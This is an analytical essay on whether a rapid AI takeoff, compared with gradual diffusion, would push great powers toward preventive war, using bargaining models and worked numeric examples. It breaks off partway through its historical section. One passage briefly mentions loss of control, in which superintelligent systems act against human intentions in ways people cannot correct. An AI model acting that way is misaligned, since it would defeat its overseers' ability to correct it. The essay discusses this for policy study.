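# How a rapid AI takeoff could lead to great-power conflict, compared with the politics of gradual diffusion

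## Fast takeoff, gradual diffusion and the states involved

Governments now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, and analysts disagree about how this will affect international politics. Much of their disagreement is about pace. If AI improves suddenly, a small lead might turn into overwhelming power within months, and rivals might fight, sabotage each other or race recklessly to avoid losing. If AI spreads through economies over decades, as electricity did, states will have time to adjust and will mostly compete over adoption, trade and technical standards.

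If companies in one country build AI that can do most of the work of scientists, engineers and military planners, the options of a rival government whose own companies lag behind depend on how fast the change comes. If it takes twenty years, the lagging government can buy, copy or steal the technology, retrain its officers, rebuild its industry and negotiate limits. It will also learn which of its fears were exaggerated. If the change takes one year, the government has roughly one annual budget to respond with, and any power plant or chip factory it orders will come too late. Its intelligence services may not know how far behind it is. Its leaders may well conclude that if they are going to do anything about the leading country's program, they have to do it now.

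### Arrival, speed and spread

People who argue about AI and world politics often confuse three questions: when human-level AI will arrive, how fast progress will be afterwards, and how fast the results will spread into use. These are worth separating because someone can expect human-level AI to arrive early and still expect very little to change quickly afterwards.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Exact definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to do most tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, whereas OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work." Forecasts shift by decades depending on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence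 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Expectations have since moved earlier. By October 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, many people expected AGI within a decade and a few thought it had already arrived.

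Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who expect a short takeoff usually point to a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and build better AI systems, which speed up the research further. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead. The online catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* includes his definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far above any rate the world economy has reached, so even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would be an upheaval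 for any foreign ministry. Most of the debate about great-power conflict concerns takeoffs that last months or a few years, and "fast" here covers that range.

How short a takeoff would be depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, puts numbers on this. Davidson starts the clock when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and stops it when AI could automate all of them. Crossing that gap takes more "effective compute," meaning computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that it takes 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude. If developers add about half an order of magnitude a year, a simple division gives the length of takeoff:

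4 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.5 per year = 8 years

A fuller model with more bottlenecks lengthens this to about twelve years if people do all the research. The figure falls to about five years if AI does part of it. Davidson ran the model many times under different assumptions and got a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and another tenth over twelve years. The range is wide because the inputs are so uncertain (the gap could plausibly be a factor of ten or a factor of a hundred million). The model also leaves out delays between building an AI system and using it, and people who expect gradual change base their case mainly on those delays.

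Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, armies and public bodies until it changes what they can do. It tends to be slow for general-purpose technologies, which improve many sectors but need complementary changes in each. Electricity is the standard example. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganized production around them, and Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across US manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. They doubt that AI will follow this precedent, because software spreads over the internet, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help organizations adopt it. However, signing up for a chatbot takes much less change than reorganizing a factory, and an army is harder still to reorganize.

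A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, makes a similar point on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe now expect AGI soon but think it will transform the physical world very slowly. Cotra asks how many years of ordinary progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields. On a fast-takeoff view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On a slower view, machines must first automate the physical side of making AI, including chip production, and the world becomes unrecognizable over years. Cotra thinks most skeptics expect AI to speed up research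 modestly or merely keep growth from slowing.

AI capabilities can also advance quickly but spread slowly. If AI companies automate their own research, capabilities could advance rapidly inside a few laboratories while the economy outside looks much as before. A rival government's intelligence analysts who watch productivity figures or military exercises would see nothing unusual until late.

### What a lead could be worth

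A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep that position. People who think AI could provide one usually argue that whoever automates AI research will pull further ahead every month, because the better system also does better research. They expect that system to then design weapons and run factories that no opponent can match. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that "a lead of mere months could be decisive."

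In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out a weakness in this argument. A serious competitor would have AI only slightly worse than the leader's. Very advanced AI might well overwhelm a country that has only today's AI, but if capabilities rise in many small steps, no single step need be enough to overwhelm a competitor that is close behind. Whether a lead of a few months would leave the competitor only slightly behind depends on how much changes in those months, and so on the speed of takeoff. Cotra thinks six months would probably be enough if they gave the leader a lead of centuries in weapons technology.

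The great powers rely on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. As long as a state has this ability, a rival cannot disarm it simply by having better computers. Some analysts worry that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers on which retaliation depends, or make missile defense work. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, even ones directed by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of losing the ability to retaliate might make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

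A state that expects to fall behind might also use force early. A pre-emptive attack responds to an enemy attack that seems imminent, as when Israel struck the Egyptian forces massing in Sinai in 1967. A preventive attack uses force or sabotage now because a rival will probably be stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 fits this description, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon to launch at the time. An attack on a rival's data centers to keep it from reaching superintelligence would normally be preventive too, because the target poses no present threat and the attacker is acting on a forecast.

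### Governments and companies in late 2026

The United States and China are the states that matter most. According to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race*, the United States leads in the underlying models and advanced chip design, and its private investment in AI is about twelve times China's. China relies more on state direction, including a national fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips and other technologies. American leaders speak openly of a race. President Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.). In 2024, a congressional commission on China called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

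It is less clear that China is in the same race. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. Joseph Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, likewise found little public evidence that the Chinese state saw an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. Its officials cared more about deploying AI widely, and technologists had reason to keep quiet about AGI because the Communist Party regards it as potentially destabilizing. Webster notes, however, that Beijing could be pursuing AGI covertly, which public evidence might not reveal.

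A few companies, rather than either government, build the leading systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A new capability exists first inside the company that developed it, so an American lead is initially one company's lead. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies own the best evidence of how far AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal productivity measures and records of code changes. Officials in Washington may therefore know less about the lead than the company's own engineers do, and officials in Beijing have to guess at both the lead and what Washington knows about it. A company's lead becomes military power only after a government gains access to the system and its armed forces learn to use it.

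Companies also have commercial reasons to talk about a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alex Karp of Palantir and Alexandr Wang, then of Scale AI, warned of Chinese competition while their firms won Pentagon work, including contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir. Webster observes that technology executives stand to gain enormously if AGI arrives soon and will do well even if it does not. These interests are a reason to check the executives' claims against other evidence, but they don't make the claims false. Some national security officials with no product to sell share the same expectations.

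Middle powers are states that do not lead in AI but have something the leaders need. Webster's examples include India, for its researchers; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, for advanced batteries; and the Middle East, as a site for data centers. Their bargaining position depends on how long the competition lasts. In a long competition, both great powers will want skilled people, components and markets from abroad, but much of what a middle power has to offer would arrive too late to affect the outcome if the contest ends within a year or two.

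### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, divides American thinking on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters believe AGI is close and that the first country to get it will gain a lasting, probably permanent, advantage. Webster puts Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk in this camp. Marathoners expect AI to change one sector after another, unevenly, with no AGI by 2030 and possibly none ever. Webster considers this the dominant view among experts in both the United States and China. Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and compare the current boom to the dot-com bubble.

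The camps would spend money differently. If the sprinters are right, Webster argues, Washington should build data centers as fast as it can, hoard advanced chips, work to stunt China's progress towards AGI, and perhaps scrap a new fighter or submarine program to pay for this. It should also expect Beijing to act aggressively, "even violently." Marathoners would focus on using AI widely and cheaply and on keeping long-term partners. Skeptics would rather buy ships and missiles. Webster recommended the marathoner's approach for the time being because it is the easiest to scale up or down, and because AGI looked unlikely in the near term. That second reason dates from August 2025 and has become weaker as people have come to expect AGI sooner. Mitre and Predd are more cautious in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, written for RAND's research program on the subject. They treat AGI as a technically credible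 possibility without committing to a date, because a government that ruled it out would have no ideas ready if it came.

Webster's scheme is a useful starting point, but the boundaries between its camps are unclear. Webster places Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology," among the skeptics, alongside people who think AI is mostly hype. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, also has three camps but bases the middle one on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. This seems the better reading, because they accept that AI may prove as important as electricity and expect the change to take decades. That puts them closer to Webster's marathoners than to anyone who calls AI a mirage.

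People who expect a fast takeoff disagree sharply about whether superintelligence can be controlled and what states should do about it. Amadori and colleagues distinguish those who think people can control it, and who expect the first state that builds it to dominate the rest, from those who foresee about the same pace of progress but expect loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and co-authors propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for sole control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to reassure China by working on safety, both on its own and jointly, and by not provoking a race that China has yet to join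 in earnest. Anyone who believes that no state can control superintelligence has reason to want every state to stop developing it, since the first to build it would lose along with everyone else.

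## The case that a fast takeoff makes war more likely

People who expect a fast takeoff disagree about whether anyone could control the result, but many of them worry that states would fight over it. They usually reason that a government about to fall hopelessly behind would rather attack while it still has a chance. Political scientists studied this motive for war long before anyone applied it to AI, and can say fairly precisely when acting on it makes sense.

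The argument about AI needs four premises:

1. AI shifts military power between states by a large amount.
2. The shift happens too quickly for the gaining state to compensate the losing one along the way.
3. The gaining state cannot credibly promise to use its new power with restraint.
4. The losing state expects a war now to be less bad than the terms it would have to accept later.

The speed of a takeoff mainly affects whether compensation is possible, but it also affects how far states can trust each other's promises and how much they know about each other.

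### Why war is a puzzle

War is expensive, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two players who have to divide $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), and any split that gives both more than $30 leaves both better off. Because war is expensive, a range of such deals exists for states too, and an explanation of a war between rational states has to show why they failed to reach any of them.

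Several familiar explanations for war fail this test. There is no world government to stop states from fighting, and sometimes both sides expect to gain more from a war than it costs them, but neither fact explains why they don't agree to a deal that both would prefer to war. A coming shift in power doesn't explain it by itself either, because the rising state wants to avoid war while it is weak and so has good reason to offer concessions that would make its rival prefer to wait.

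Fearon finds three things that could stop rational governments from making such a deal. One side may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep the deal, which is a commitment problem. Each side may have private information about its strength or determination, and reasons to misrepresent it. Or they may be quarreling over something indivisible, such as which prince will sit on a throne. Fearon thinks indivisible issues rarely explain wars, because governments can usually trade something else or pay each other. Leaders also go to war because they make mistakes or because other people suffer the consequences. Fearon doesn't deny that those cases matter, but he sets them aside.

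### Promises that a stronger state would break

In 1914, German leaders feared the consequences of Russia's growing military power. Russia might have gladly promised not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans once it was stronger, and Germany and Austria might have preferred that promise to a war, but nothing would have held Russia to it. Fearon explains that the declining state in such a case "fears the peace it will have to accept" when its rival has more bargaining power, whether or not it expects an attack. This can happen even if both sides understand each other perfectly and neither is especially aggressive.

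Fearon thinks the fear of decline contributed to the First World War but did not cause it by itself. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their fear of decline made them more willing to risk war if it didn't. If the fear of falling behind in AI works the same way, it may make governments more reckless in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, more often than it leads them to launch a sudden attack on a rival's data centers.

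Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows exactly where speed comes in. Suppose state 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. To prevent an attack, state 1 has to offer state 2 at least as much as it could get by fighting now. It can hand over part of this at once, but it has to promise the rest for later, and by then it may be strong enough to stop paying. State 2 can see this coming. Powell proves that fighting must break out at some point if

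δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M is what each state could secure by fighting at a given time, B is the value of everything the two will ever divide, and δ is the weight they put on the next period relative to the present one. The left side is how much the rising state's power grows from one period to the next. The right side is what the two states would lose between them by fighting. War follows when the growth in a single period is larger than that loss.

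If states care about the future almost as much as the present and power shifts in a single jump, the condition becomes simpler. The declining state fights if s × (1 − w) is greater than w, where s is the rise in the rising state's chance of victory and w is the share of the prize that war destroys. Any shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause war if fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, but no shift is large enough if it would destroy half, because s cannot exceed 1.

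*AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. States keep many of their promises today because they will deal with each other again and can expect punishment if they cheat. If one state got far enough ahead, especially with technology its rivals did not know about, it might take control of the world before anyone could retaliate. It would then have little reason to keep its earlier promises. A state that was behind might consider this possibility and decide that it had no better option than to start a war first.

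Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, makes a similar case about superintelligence, but stresses that rivals would not necessarily find the technology itself unacceptable. A country that could guarantee to share the benefits and leave others alone would be offering its rivals something much better than nuclear war. But a decisive strategic advantage would remove every outside penalty for breaking that guarantee. Delaney estimates that a country that developed superintelligence alone would have an over 50% chance of gaining such an advantage.

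Much of the argument depends on that estimate, which has little support. A reader who replied to Delaney's post had looked into the same question and put the chance below 10%, mainly because nuclear retaliation is so hard to prevent. Another reader expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses appearing gradually. Rival governments would then react to it more as they did to computers than to the atomic bomb. Both objections are to the premise that AI shifts power by a large amount, or at least that governments would notice in time. If they are right, a fast takeoff could happen without giving anyone a strong reason to attack.

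Concessions can create commitment problems of their own. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. Powell reports that a state can safely make a long series of such concessions if each one changes the balance of power only slightly, but bargaining can break down when a single concession changes it a lot. Selling advanced chips to a rival might be a concession of this kind. A government could accept a rival buying somewhat more computing power each year under a long agreement, but it would be much more reluctant to sell if the next shipment might let the rival automate its AI research.

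### What rivals cannot see

Secrecy can prevent a deal even when both sides would keep it. In Fearon's $100 example, if each player has private reasons to be certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Talking does not easily solve this, because a state that wants better terms will exaggerate its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Russian military had a low opinion of Japan's forces. The Japanese had good reason to think they could do well, but the Russians would not have believed them if they had said so, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

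AI makes this problem harder. Delaney notes that satellites can show how large a data center is, but not what algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting systems are, and developers may keep their best systems internal for longer. Fast progress would also make information out of date sooner. A six-month-old estimate of a rival's AI would still be useful if capabilities doubled every few years, but close to worthless if the rival's systems had advanced several generations since. Cotton-Barratt adds that a state with a secret technological advantage may be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale, because its opponent would learn from the demonstration and respond. The state would have to keep the advantage secret or use it all at once.

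Better information does not always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain became more certain about Hitler's aims in 1939 and went to war because it had learned that he was an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. A government that gained a clear view of its rival's AI program might discover that its fears were exaggerated or that it had only eight months left to act.

Indivisibility is a weaker reason to expect war than it seems. Two states could share control of a superintelligence or agree in advance to divide what it produces, even though only one can build it first. Powell argues that even a truly indivisible prize would not explain a war. If each side has some chance of winning the prize by force, both would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the losses of war. They don't do this because the loser could refuse to accept the result, which is a commitment problem.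 Cotton-Barratt thinks AI might produce a few disputes that are hard to split, for example if one state wanted nobody to build powerful AI and another was determined to build it, but does not expect such disputes to be a major cause of war.

### A worked example

A simplified version of Fearon's model of preventive war shows how much the likelihood of war can depend on the speed of takeoff. The numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones for the United States and China.

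Two states divide a stake worth 1 a year. The declining state would win a war with probability p today and probability q next year. The winner keeps the whole stake from then on. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c a year. That state values a benefit next year at d times the same benefit now, where d is the discount factor. Values below are long-run averages per year.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect p − c. If it waits, the best it can hope for this year is the entire stake, and one year's stake makes up a share 1 − d of the long-run total. From next year on, the rising state will offer it only just enough to keep it from fighting then. That is worth q − c, or zero if war would leave it worse off than getting nothing. The declining state therefore fights now if

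p − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, q − c)

Take d = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 0.1. In the fast case, the declining state's chance of winning falls by 40 points within a year, so that q = 0.2:

Fight now: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

Wait: 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.19

The declining state fights even if the rising state offers it everything this year, because one year of concessions can't make up for what it would lose in all the years that follow.

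Now suppose the same 40-point fall takes twenty years, at 2 points a year. Fighting now is still worth 0.5, but q is 0.58 and waiting looks much better:

Wait: 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.58 − 0.1) = 0.532

The declining state keeps the peace in the first year if the rising state lets it have at least 68% of that year's stake, and the same comparison favors peace in every later year. Only the pace has changed. The slower shift gives the rising state time to compensate the declining state before the rising state becomes strong enough to refuse.

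With these numbers, fighting becomes worthwhile once the chance of winning falls by more than about 5.6 percentage points a year. A steady 40-point fall would lead to war if it took seven years or less. Some of Tom Davidson's estimates of the length of takeoff are shorter than that and others are longer, though military power might shift more slowly than AI improves.

In the fast case, doubling the cost of war, c, from 0.1 to 0.2 does almost nothing to deter it. War becomes less attractive now, but it also becomes less attractive next year, so the rising state can demand more concessions then. Higher costs become an effective deterrent only when the declining state would rather give in next year than fight. If c is at least 0.5, peace holds even in the fast case. A nuclear war would presumably cost far more than that, so much of the disagreement about AI and war concerns whether AI could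 make such a war less costly for one side.

Giving in may also be worse than getting nothing. If the state would lose its sovereignty by submitting, and its leaders value that loss at −1 a year, then waiting is worth only 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and c has to reach 1.4 before they prefer to submit. This assumes that the state loses only the stake if it is defeated in war. If defeat would also end its sovereignty, fighting is less attractive and the threshold drops to 1.0. Either way, fear of domination makes peace much harder to keep. The weaker state's leaders' beliefs about the stronger state's intentions could matter as much as the weapons on either side.

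### No peace to find, or one that leaders miss

In the fast case of the worked example, there is no deal that the declining state would accept and the rising state would keep. Cotton-Barratt calls this "fundamental instability." Examples include a technology that makes nuclear retaliation impossible, and a state that will soon outmatch the rest of the world and cannot credibly promise not to disempower everyone else.

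Cotton-Barratt's other category is "failure to navigate," in which a workable peace exists but leaders don't reach it. This could easily happen in the slow case of the worked example, where waiting is worth only slightly more than fighting (0.532 against 0.5). If the declining state's leaders believed that their chances were falling by 6 points a year when the true figure was 2, they would attack even though waiting was the better choice. They might also hold out for a larger share because they thought it was fair, and end up at war over the difference.

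A fast takeoff makes such failures more likely because leaders would have only months to understand a strategic situation that nobody had faced before. The workable agreements might be complicated and lack a precedent that either side trusted. Cotton-Barratt also expects frightening and rapid change to strengthen national pride. This could rule out some good agreements, particularly any that required states to hand some of their sovereignty to an international body.

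Leaders' interests may also diverge from their countries'. Cotton-Barratt worries that dictators could come to hope that AI will let them rule without anyone's support, and that elected leaders could stop expecting the next election to decide their future. Powell's model shows how such interests can produce a war. In it, a ruling faction is more likely to keep power after a victorious war than after a peaceful settlement, and its rivals at home cannot credibly promise to look after it if it loses office. The faction may then choose a war that leaves the country as a whole worse off.

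Cotton-Barratt thinks failure to navigate is probably the easier problem to reduce, since better analysis and early work on agreements would help. Cotton-Barratt also treats the pace of AI progress as a cause of the danger in its own right. A lasting slowdown would help, but a temporary pause might backfire if development became more explosive afterwards, or if some states carried on in secret. This fits the worked example, where the outcome depends on the size of the fall in any one year. A five-year pause followed by a 40-point fall in the sixth year would postpone the war without preventing it.

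Cotton-Barratt gives no confident estimate of how likely any of this is, but argues that even a 50/50 chance of a tenfold rise or a tenfold fall in the yearly risk of nuclear war would be alarming, because that risk seems fairly low today and a rise would do far more harm than a fall would do good.

### Hidden programs and visible ones

The worked example treats the shift in power as outside either state's control. But governments and companies decide to build AI systems, and a state that expects to provoke an attack could decide not to. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments. They show that if a rival can see the investment perfectly, its threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. War becomes possible when a state can invest in secret, because it may be tempted to gain the new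 power before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive proof that a program exists.

A very fast shift in power does not have to lead to war if the state gaining power can stop and its rival can monitor what it is doing. But AI seems unlikely to meet these conditions. A company can improve its algorithms without visibly changing its data center, whereas satellites can spot a nuclear program's test craters and cooling towers. A shorter takeoff also gives the rival less time to notice the investment, make a threat and see whether it has worked. And a company that improves its systems for commercial reasons may keep going despite a foreign government's objections, even if its own government wants it to stop.

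*Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, offers a more hopeful result. In its model, a declining state does not know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own, so it responds with limited containment. This gives a hostile rising state less reason to fake cooperation, which makes cooperation better evidence of good intentions. That evidence is enough to avert a preventive war even when the shift in power is large, and war becomes rational only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. A fast takeoff would leave little time to gather such evidence, because governments learn about each other's intentions by watching what they do over time. Six months of good behavior reveals much less about a rival than fifteen years does, and the rival may have behaved well only because it was waiting to become stronger.

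### Slow shifts can cause wars too

In bargaining theory, relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist for long enough. Krainin (2015) derives a condition under which this happens and shows that the war may come only after a delay. Powell's condition for war compares the shift in a single period with what the states save by keeping the peace, so a long decline can be too small to meet the condition in any one period and still add up to a very large loss.

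The worked example gives a similar result if the declining state is patient. With d = 0.99 instead of 0.9, next year matters almost as much as this year, and one year's stake makes up only 1% of the long-run total. The fall of 2 points a year now leads to war:

Fight now: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

Wait: 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.58 − 0.1) = 0.485

A government that thought in terms of centuries would fight over a decline of little more than half a point a year. Few governments behave like this, perhaps because they are less patient or because they doubt that anyone can predict the balance of power so far ahead. It is easier to dismiss a forecast that a rival will be stronger in twenty years than a forecast that it will be stronger next spring. This may be a better reason to fear a fast takeoff than the model's arithmetic.

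The cost of a long rivalry can also lead a government to consider war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Dwight Eisenhower discussed the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. Eisenhower feared that this cost would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship, and considered whether the country might then have a duty to start a war. Powell explains that a country must pay for deterrence every year, whereas a successful war would end the expense. If AI spread slowly, the great powers would have more time to reach an agreement. But if they had to spend heavily on defenses for decades without one, their leaders could start to see war as a way to end the expense.

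### Kreps and Brundage on whether speed is the danger

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a quick race would be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues nearly the opposite in the next chapter.

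Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. Each government then has reason to assume the worst, arm itself and consider acting before it falls behind. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances there are to miscalculate. Once it arrives, AGI might reduce the danger by helping governments forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, especially if several countries tested their plans on simulations with shared protocols.

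Kreps's conclusion depends on generous assumptions. The race has to be open enough for governments and competing companies to follow test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the ambiguous period is long and shortening it is valuable. If AGI is less than a decade away, as many people now expect, there is much less to gain from shortening that period, and speeding up progress further would also leave less time to prepare.

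Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and sees the pace of competition as the main problem. Companies already cut corners to keep up. In 2025 they reported outside testing that lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Brundage expects governments to face the same pressure as they adopt AI for national security, since each will find that being more careful than the others puts it at too great a disadvantage.

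Brundage describes two dangers that concern war directly. In a "flash war," automated military systems react to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before any leader understands what is happening, much as trading programs caused the sudden stock market crash of 2010. Brundage also warns that a state might start a "preemptive" (more commonly called preventive) war over a rival's AI, because states could have too little time to work out how to avoid one. The United States and the Soviet Union took years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up military talks and confidence-building measures. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and nobody has done comparable work in advance.

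The evidence about shortened testing is solid, but it only shows how companies behave in a commercial race. The claim that armies would act the same way is a plausible guess. Kreps's historical evidence is also weak in one respect, because either author could use the Cold War crises as an example. Those crises happened while both sides were uncertain, but also while nuclear technology was advancing very quickly, from the first atomic bomb to intercontinental missiles in little more than a decade.

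Kreps and Brundage also disagree less directly than their titles suggest, because Kreps recommends a fast race that rivals can watch, while Brundage fears one run largely in secret. Openness would help prevent wars that Fearon attributes to private information. It would do much less about a commitment problem, since in Fearon's model of preventive war both sides already agree on how strong each is and will become. A lagging government that could see its rival's progress clearly would still want to know what the rival planned to do with its lead. Debs and Monteiro suggest one way openness might help even then, but it works only if a government that sees a dangerous program can stop it with a threat.

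The volume's editors think the dispute depends partly on whether competition makes openness less likely. Brundage gives some reason to think it does. A leading company that publishes its progress helps its competitors catch up, and a leading state that does so may provoke the attack it wants to avoid. Kreps concedes that a state that opens its program while its rival stays secret could be at a disadvantage, and that China might see secrecy as a way to get ahead. Kreps answers that openness can come in small, verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power and auditing hardware. Those steps take years to negotiate, so they would have to be well under way before a fast takeoff began.

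## The case that AI will spread gradually

People who expect AI to spread the way electricity did argue that a country becomes powerful by using a new technology throughout its economy and armed forces, and that this has always taken decades. On this view, the first country to invent something would have a head start, but its rivals would have time to catch up.

### Why wide use could matter more than invention

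Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues against leading-sector theory, which the historian Paul Kennedy helped to popularize. An International Monetary Fund review of the book (2024) describes the theory as the belief that the first country to adopt a disruptive technology in key industries will dominate the world economy. According to the theory, that country profits from having the new industries almost to itself while they are growing fastest. Someone applying this theory to AI would watch which country had the best AI companies and how long those companies could keep competitors out.

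Ding cares most about economic power because a state can convert it into other kinds. In ChinaTalk's interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding describes a recurring pattern in which one country's productivity grows faster than its rivals' for a long time, and it then turns its wealth into military and diplomatic strength. The length of time matters because small differences in growth compound. A country that grows one percentage point faster than its rival gains about 5% on it in five years, but nearly 50% in forty.

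A single industry can rarely keep a whole economy ahead for that long. Ding uses electric vehicles as an example in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). Advances in AI will change how companies make electric vehicles, but better electric vehicles do little for AI. General-purpose technologies such as steam, electricity and computing have much wider effects and keep improving for decades. Ding thinks AI is probably another. Patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than patents that cite biotechnology, which is an early sign of this. Ding admits that such predictions have been wrong before. Twenty years ago, many people expected nanotechnology to transform the economy.

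Ding, too, uses the slow electrification of factories to explain why these technologies take so long to spread. Owners had to replace the central engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts, with a separate motor for each machine. They also needed central power stations, which depended on advances in steam turbines. Ding finds that technologies of this kind have often taken four or five decades to reach their full effect.

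Some invented numbers show why a country with inferior technology might still come out ahead. Suppose country A's AI raises productivity by 50% wherever firms have learned to use it, while country B's older AI raises it by 40%. Firms in A use AI in a fifth of the economy, and firms in B use it in three-fifths:

Country A: 0.2 × 50% = 10%

Country B: 0.6 × 40% = 24%

B's AI could be less than half as useful as A's, and B would still gain more.

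Ding argues that how widely a country uses a technology depends on its "skill infrastructure," meaning the schools, universities and professional bodies that train large numbers of people to apply it. Countries close to the frontier have access to roughly the same inventions, because no country can monopolize a field as broad as electricity or AI. They differ more in how many people can adapt those inventions to a particular mine, bank or hospital. In Ding's words, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most." Engineering disciplines help by turning scattered know-how into standard methods that someone of average ability can learn.

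### Three industrial revolutions

Ding's article *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* tests the two theories against each other and covers the same three cases as the book.

In the first industrial revolution, Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands. Leading-sector theory attributes this to Britain's early dominance of fast-growing new industries, above all cotton textiles. Ding attributes it to the slower spread of iron machinery through the rest of the British economy. France also produced many of the period's major breakthroughs, so superior inventors don't explain Britain's lead. Britain's advantage was that more of its mechanics and machinists understood applied mechanics.

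In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany led the world in advanced chemicals, and the United States sent its best chemistry students there for their doctorates. Yet the United States overtook Britain in both size and efficiency, whereas a leading-sector theorist would have expected Germany to replace Britain as the foremost economy. Ding attributes this to American firms learning to make products from interchangeable parts, first in a few industries and then in many, including sewing machines and bicycles. Land-grant universities across the country trained the mechanical engineers who spread the method.

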